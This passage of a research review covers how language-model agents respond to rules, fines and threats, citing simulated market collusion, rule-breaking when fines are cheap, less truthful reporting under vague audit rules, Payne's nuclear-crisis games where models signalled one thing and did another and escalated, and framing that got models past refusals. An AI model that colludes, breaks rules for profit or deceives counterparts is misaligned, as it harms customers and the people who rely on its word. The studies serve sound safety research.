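The enforced rules lowered the mean tier for every pair. The written prohibition did not reliably improve results, and the two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with the prohibition than without it.

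The controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no enforcement. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5. Reading the notice apparently did not make most firms comply, and they changed their behavior only after a warning or a fine.

### Publishing the rules or enforcing them

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from publishing the rules. Compared with the written prohibition, the enforced regime added not only fines but also feedback on the firm's own conduct, news of its rival's standing, and repeated advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that follows this advice lowers its tier directly, even if the threat of a fine has no effect on it.

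Two further versions would separate these effects. One would impose the same fines without sending notices, so a firm would see only that its profits had fallen. The other would send the same notices but never deduct anything. If the undisclosed fines worked as well as the full regime, publication would add little. If they worked much less well, the firms must have needed the notices to understand what the fines were for.

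The detector and the final score also use nearly the same measures, so the penalties push firms towards a good score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just under the fixed thresholds. For example, relief from penalties requires a concentration of at most 0.65. Unless another test flagged it, one of two firms could then keep 77% of a good's sales, compared with 64% in the Nash equilibrium above. The simulated regulator also sees every firm's exact output, which few real regulators do.

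The researchers were testing their own framework, which they promote as a general approach to AI alignment. They chose the penalties after trial runs but fixed them before collecting the 90 reported runs. A test by an independent team using different measures, including the prices customers pay, would provide stronger evidence.

### Hidden penalties and empty warnings

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes close to the missing comparison. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods. In one version, their prompts warned that a regulator was watching and might impose penalties, but it never did. In another, the simulation deducted penalties from their profits without telling them why. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and a firm that kept charging the monopoly price would have lost about half its profit.

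On Garra's index, 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit.

| | Collusion index | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| **No regulator** | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning without penalties** | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| **Penalties without a warning** | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

Garra searched the agents' written plans and found no clear evidence that they had noticed a regulator. So penalties can restrain sellers that don't know the rule, if the sellers play long enough to learn from their profits. These estimates are rough because they come from seven runs of one model. The prompt also told the agents to avoid undermining profitability. With a prompt that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged slightly below the Nash level in all three versions. Garra didn't test a penalty that was both announced and enforced, so the study doesn't show whether disclosure would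 have helped further.

If agents have to learn about a penalty from experience, its frequency may matter more than its size. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applied audits while training a model and held the product of the audit rate and the fine constant. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 raised the model's win rate with a judge only slightly, from 0.666 without audits to 0.672. The win rate rose by about 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. A rational agent that knew the odds would treat these combinations of audit rate and fine as equivalent, but a model that learns from experience can respond to a penalty only after encountering it.

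Warnings alone have had very different effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling a small DeepSeek model its behaviour would be monitored lowered its profit gain from 0.44 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the monopoly level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices from 57% above the Nash level to 29% below it, close to cost. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 Mini firms that did worse under a written prohibition. Keppo and colleagues studied prices instead of quantities, used a different instruction and ran each condition only five times, any of which could explain the difference. It seems too strong to conclude that written prohibitions don't work on language models.

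### When announcing a fine backfires

Stating a precise penalty can also lead an agent to conclude that breaking the rule is worth it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. The researchers varied what the prompt said about enforcement and ran 25 trials for each combination.

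When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. That fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it is profitable on average unless an audit is certain. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100%. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, complied at every level of enforcement when the rule was phrased as a requirement.

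Evidence of enforcement had a stronger effect than the small fine. When the regulation was worded more neutrally and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials, but in 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. The notices in *Institutional AI* also told each firm about its rival's penalties, which may have made the rules more credible. But when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline under the same conditions, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time.

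Models may also fail to work out what an announced rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how truthfully to report the factors behind their answers. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, they nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, which was the truthful one if the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report. When the prompt described only the audit rule, they chose truthful reports much less often. A regulator that publishes a rulebook may therefore have to explain what the rules mean for each choice.

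The effect of punishment also depends on who punishes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting players punish one another raised people's final contributions to a shared pot by about twelve tokens, but slightly lowered the contributions of language-model agents, which punished the wrong players.

### Pricing algorithms as commitments

Sellers can also, in effect, publish rules of their own. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) study firms whose software responds automatically to rivals' prices. They show that simple algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete without an agreement. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), this result depends on a firm committing to a price or an algorithm for a while, so that its rival has to take it as given.

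Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. The number of units each shop sells is 28, minus its own price, plus two-thirds of its rival's price.

| | Shop 1's price | Shop 2's price | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both set prices at the same time** | 21 | 21 | 441 | 441 |
| **Shop 2 can react faster** | 24 | 22 | 448 | 484 |
| **Both use an automatic rule** | 28 | 28 | 523 | 523 |
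| **Prices that maximise joint profit** | 42 | 42 | 588 | 588 |

In the second row, shop 1 changes its price once a week and shop 2 reacts within an hour. Shop 1 is now a Stackelberg leader. It can safely charge more than 21 because it knows shop 2 will respond by raising its own price. Shop 1 earns less than shop 2, but both earn more than before, so shop 1 may have no reason to buy faster software.

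In the third row, both shops use the rule "charge 14 plus half the rival's price". If shop 1 cut its price from 28 to about 23 while shop 2 stayed at 28, shop 1's profit would rise to 544. But shop 2's rule immediately lowers its price to about 26, which leaves shop 1 with only 508. Each shop earns the most by charging 28, given the other's rule. Fixed prices of 21 are also an equilibrium, so the rules make higher prices possible without guaranteeing them. If shop 1 could change its price faster than shop 2's rule reacts, it could earn the extra profit until shop 2 lowered its price.

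Neither shop has to publish its code. A shop can learn its rival's rule by changing its own price and watching the response, which is much cheaper than testing a threat of retaliation. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay used hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found evidence that the retailers had different pricing technologies.

Prices can rise even when the responding algorithm makes no threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) compares choosing a pricing algorithm to a Stackelberg game. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), which summarises this line of work, prices rise above the competitive level if one seller commits to any "no-regret" learning algorithm and the other roughly maximises its profit against it. No-regret algorithms are a broad class that do about as well in the long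 run as the best single price would have done.

Language-model sellers also seem to rely on seeing each other's prices to keep their own high. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% above the Nash price, but only 7% above it when one of them had less access to its rival's past prices. Making sellers more visible to each other could therefore hurt customers, even though making them more visible to a regulator could help.

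Rules against collusion may miss prices that rise this way. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats these price increases as a separate kind of harm to consumers because the firms are still competing. Each shop in the example chooses its rule independently to maximise its own profit, as the written prohibition in *Institutional AI* required firms to do.

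## Threats between language models in simulated nuclear crises

No regulator can fine a state in a nuclear crisis, so each side's threats influence the other side only as far as it believes them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers and recorded what they said they would do and what they did. The models' threats rarely made the other side back down, and being believed did not reliably prevent conflict.

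### Separating signals from actions

Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, which loosely resembles the early Cold War.

Every turn, each agent chose one of 30 actions. The agents read only descriptions of the actions, but the simulation assigned each one a number. Limited sanctions counted as 20, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration as 125, a nuclear strike on a military target as 450, a threat to destroy cities as 850, and an all-out nuclear attack as 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

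Before acting, each agent assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and issued a public signal stating what it would do that turn and how it would respond to certain steps by the opponent. It could then act differently. According to Payne's detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, although another passage treats signals as communication within the turn. If the detailed description is right, a signal could not influence the opponent's action that turn and could only build a reputation or warn about later turns.

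Each agent saw the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent took a nuclear action that went far beyond its signal, the agent kept a record of that action for longer, and the record's weight fell by about 15% a turn. Payne measured credibility by comparing signals with actions and by having each agent rate its opponent.

| | Action matched signal | Went further | Fell short | Opponents rated signals highly credible | Opponents rated resolve highly credible |
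|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 75% | 10% | 15% | 52% | 51% |
| **Claude** | 72% | 18% | 11% | 51% | 46% |
| **Gemini** | 50% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 26% |

Honesty varied with the situation, as it did with the broken announcements in economic games. Claude's actions below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time. Its actions between 200 and 500 went further than its signals 70% of the time, and those above 500 did so 60% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

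The scoring may account for some of this pattern. Payne counts an action as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. An agent that signals limited sanctions (20) and then launches air strikes (60) is therefore counted as matching its signal. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step there usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting by the action taken also makes the most extreme actions likely to exceed their signals, because few signals could have been higher.

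### How often threats led to retreat

The agents issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of these (27%). Opponents stepped down after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes signals and threats. For actions rated 450 or more, the rate fell to 18% according to Payne's main text, or 14% (4 of 28) according to the appendix.

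These figures do not measure how well the threats deterred. If A threatens to respond to a nuclear strike and B continues its conventional attack without using nuclear weapons, the threat may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure because B did not step down. Knowing how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them would also help.

The figures are better evidence that threats seldom forced the other side to back down. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no agent chose any of them. The mildest action any agent took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

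### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out wins in games between copies of one model.

| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
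| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| **Gemini** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 took an action rated 450 or more in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A simple explanation from game theory is that a threat to respond next turn cannot deter an opponent on the last turn, when restraint can no longer bring later benefits. One GPT-5.2 agent, behind on the last turn, reasoned that it had no future turn in which to recover.

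However, the deadline games also had different stories. In one, both agents were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that they faced the destruction of their regime and had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

One of these games also shows that a signal's effect depends on when the other side can see it. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold on turn 19. Instead, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725). Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but the signal that turn was accurate, and Gemini apparently could not read it in time.

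The simulation then turned GPT-5.2's choice into an all-out attack. Whenever an agent chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving it one to three steps up the scale. The affected agent knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No agent told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

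In 95% of games, at least one side took an action rated 450 or more, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate actual use, because the actions rated 850 and 950 are threats. There were three all-out attacks. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

### When a believed threat does not keep the peace

Payne reports nuclear use on turn 4 and a win on turn 7 when Claude played Claude, the pairing he says had the highest mutual credibility. This conflicts with the logic of the retaliation example, in which A left the resource alone because it believed B's threat. By that logic, two sides that believe each other's threats should both hold back.

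Turn 4 probably marks the first nuclear signal, and the first strike may have come slightly later, because the same table gives turn 6 for GPT-5.2 against itself, a game in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. On turn 5, one Claude agent wrote that both sides had entered "nuclear signaling territory", and then ordered several nuclear strikes. On turn 7, the agent that had been close to defeat two turns earlier threatened the other's cities. Its opponent chose a weaker threat, and the difference between the two actions decided the game.

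The retaliation example leaves out the possibility that B will attack even if A complies. Suppose A gets 0 if it complies and B leaves it alone, but −10 if B attacks anyway. If A strikes first, it gets 2 if B yields and −4 if B fights back.

| Chance that B fights back if struck | Chance that B attacks if A complies | A expects from complying | A expects from striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
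| 90% | 0% | 0 | −3.4 |
| 90% | 50% | −5 | −3.4 |

In the second row, B's threat is more credible than in the first, and A has more reason to comply. In the third row, A believes the threat just as firmly but strikes because it thinks B may attack even if it complies. B's threat deters A only if A believes that complying will keep it safe. A reputation for following through on aggressive plans can both strengthen the threat and weaken this assurance.

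Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that when a state comes to believe another is hostile, it often looks for new allies, builds up its arms or strikes first. Models of crises that let a state only back down or stand firm therefore leave out important responses.

Payne's rules did little to protect an agent that complied. It lost territory whenever its opponent acted more aggressively, and a large enough gap could end the game before it could retaliate. Restraint was still possible if both sides expected it. GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns against itself without nuclear use, although Payne rates both sides of that pairing as highly credible too. In the other open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents also believed what it said and took advantage of its restraint. The two self-play games used different scenarios, so it's unclear how much of the difference between them came from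 the models.

### Clear red lines and deliberate ambiguity

A red line is a disclosed rule that a certain action will bring a certain response. An opponent that doesn't know about the line may cross it by mistake, which is the argument for making it clear. But with a clear line, the opponent also knows how far it can safely go. An ambiguous line may make it stop earlier, and leaves the defender free not to respond.

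Suppose an attacker decides once how many steps to take, up to ten, and gains 1 from each. Crossing the defender's line triggers a response that reduces the attacker's payoff by either 12 or 8. The defender either announces a line at step 6 or keeps the line hidden, in which case the attacker thinks it is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps.

| Cost of the response | Line announced at step 6 | Line hidden |
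|---|---|---|
| **12** | Attacker takes 5 steps | Attacker takes none |
| **8** | Attacker takes 5 steps | Attacker takes all 10 and triggers the response |

When the line is hidden, each extra step adds 1 to the attacker's gain and raises its expected loss by a tenth of the damage the response would do. Every step is worthwhile if that damage is 8, and none is if it is 12. Ambiguity can therefore work better than a clear line or much worse, depending on how much the attacker fears the response, which the defender may not know.

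In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) analyse a small power that can refuse inspections, leaving a big power unsure whether the small power is armed. They find that this ambiguity can substitute for acquiring weapons, because a government protected by doubt has less reason to invest in them. The paper was partly a response to the behaviour of Iraq, Iran and Israel, according to the seminar report *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008).

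In a simplified example, a big power gains 2 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. If it can inspect, it attacks only unarmed countries, so every small power arms if it would lose less by arming than by being attacked. Suppose instead that all the small powers refuse inspections, and 30% arm anyway for reasons such as prestige. An attack then gives the big power 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 on average, so it doesn't attack, and the other 70% are safe without weapons. The armed countries have to refuse inspections too, or a refusal would reveal that a country was unarmed.

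If only 20% arm, the big power expects 0.4 from attacking. It then attacks, and one time in five it ends up at war with an armed country. Baliga and Sjöström likewise warn that hiding information can lead to serious mistakes, and they add in their abstract that ambiguity does not always protect the small power. Ambiguity may also help a country with two enemies. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, one enemy would attack the country if it were weak and the other would strike first if it were becoming strong, so revealing either condition is dangerous.

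Payne's games do not test these results, because each agent received an estimate of the other's forces every turn and was uncertain about the other's intentions instead. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, find that uncertainty can trigger conflict when each side answers expected aggression with more aggression, and can promote peace when each side answers it with more caution. Payne's agents mostly answered escalation with escalation, which is a reason to doubt that ambiguity would have reduced conflict between them.

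Gemini came closest to using deliberate ambiguity. It described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, but won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. Some of this language came from the prompt, which described one leader as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase that Gemini repeated.

The games do not clearly show that explicit red lines work better than vague threats. In the examples that Payne quotes, Claude warned that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an immediate and overwhelming response, whereas GPT-5.2 promised only "appropriate measures". Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. If those examples are typical, the clearer wording made little difference.

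None of these threats was binding, since an agent could ignore its own red line on the next turn. A better test would let an agent adopt a rule that the simulation carried out automatically, and compare games in which the opponent could read the full rule, a vague version or none of it. Some of these rules should also prevent the agent from attacking an opponent that complied.

### The same decision without an opponent

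Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on single decisions. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation. In each of these, the model recommends one of three options to a named nuclear state: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

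Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the contrast with Payne's deadline games isn't only due to different models.

Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than individual choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two agents made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. A 9% chance would give about 95%. A critique of Payne's study, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that each model took actions rated 450 or more in at most 11% of its choices. The rest of the difference may come from facing an opponent, from the deadlines, or from rules that rewarded aggression.

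The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent with a copy of such a model could not find its red line by asking once, and asking many times would reveal only the probability of each answer.

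The models' choices depended more on which state they advised than on added pressure. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so models may take a state's published rule into account when they advise it. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between states may be strategically appropriate.

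### How far the results depend on the simulation

With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change Payne's results considerably. Another objection in the critique is that Payne's totals include accidents, which could only make actions more aggressive. This matters most for all-out war, since accidents caused two of the three cases. Payne reports this but still cites GPT-5.2's results as evidence that it was willing to escalate to all-out war.

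Small changes to a prompt can also change how models respond. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine answered when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Their choices may therefore reflect how they play games more than what they would advise in a real crisis.

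Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested and may behave differently, but they also seem to be affected by framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight chose escalation more often when the prompt emphasised coercion, although the escalation options were steps such as economic pressure and leaving an alliance, not nuclear strikes.
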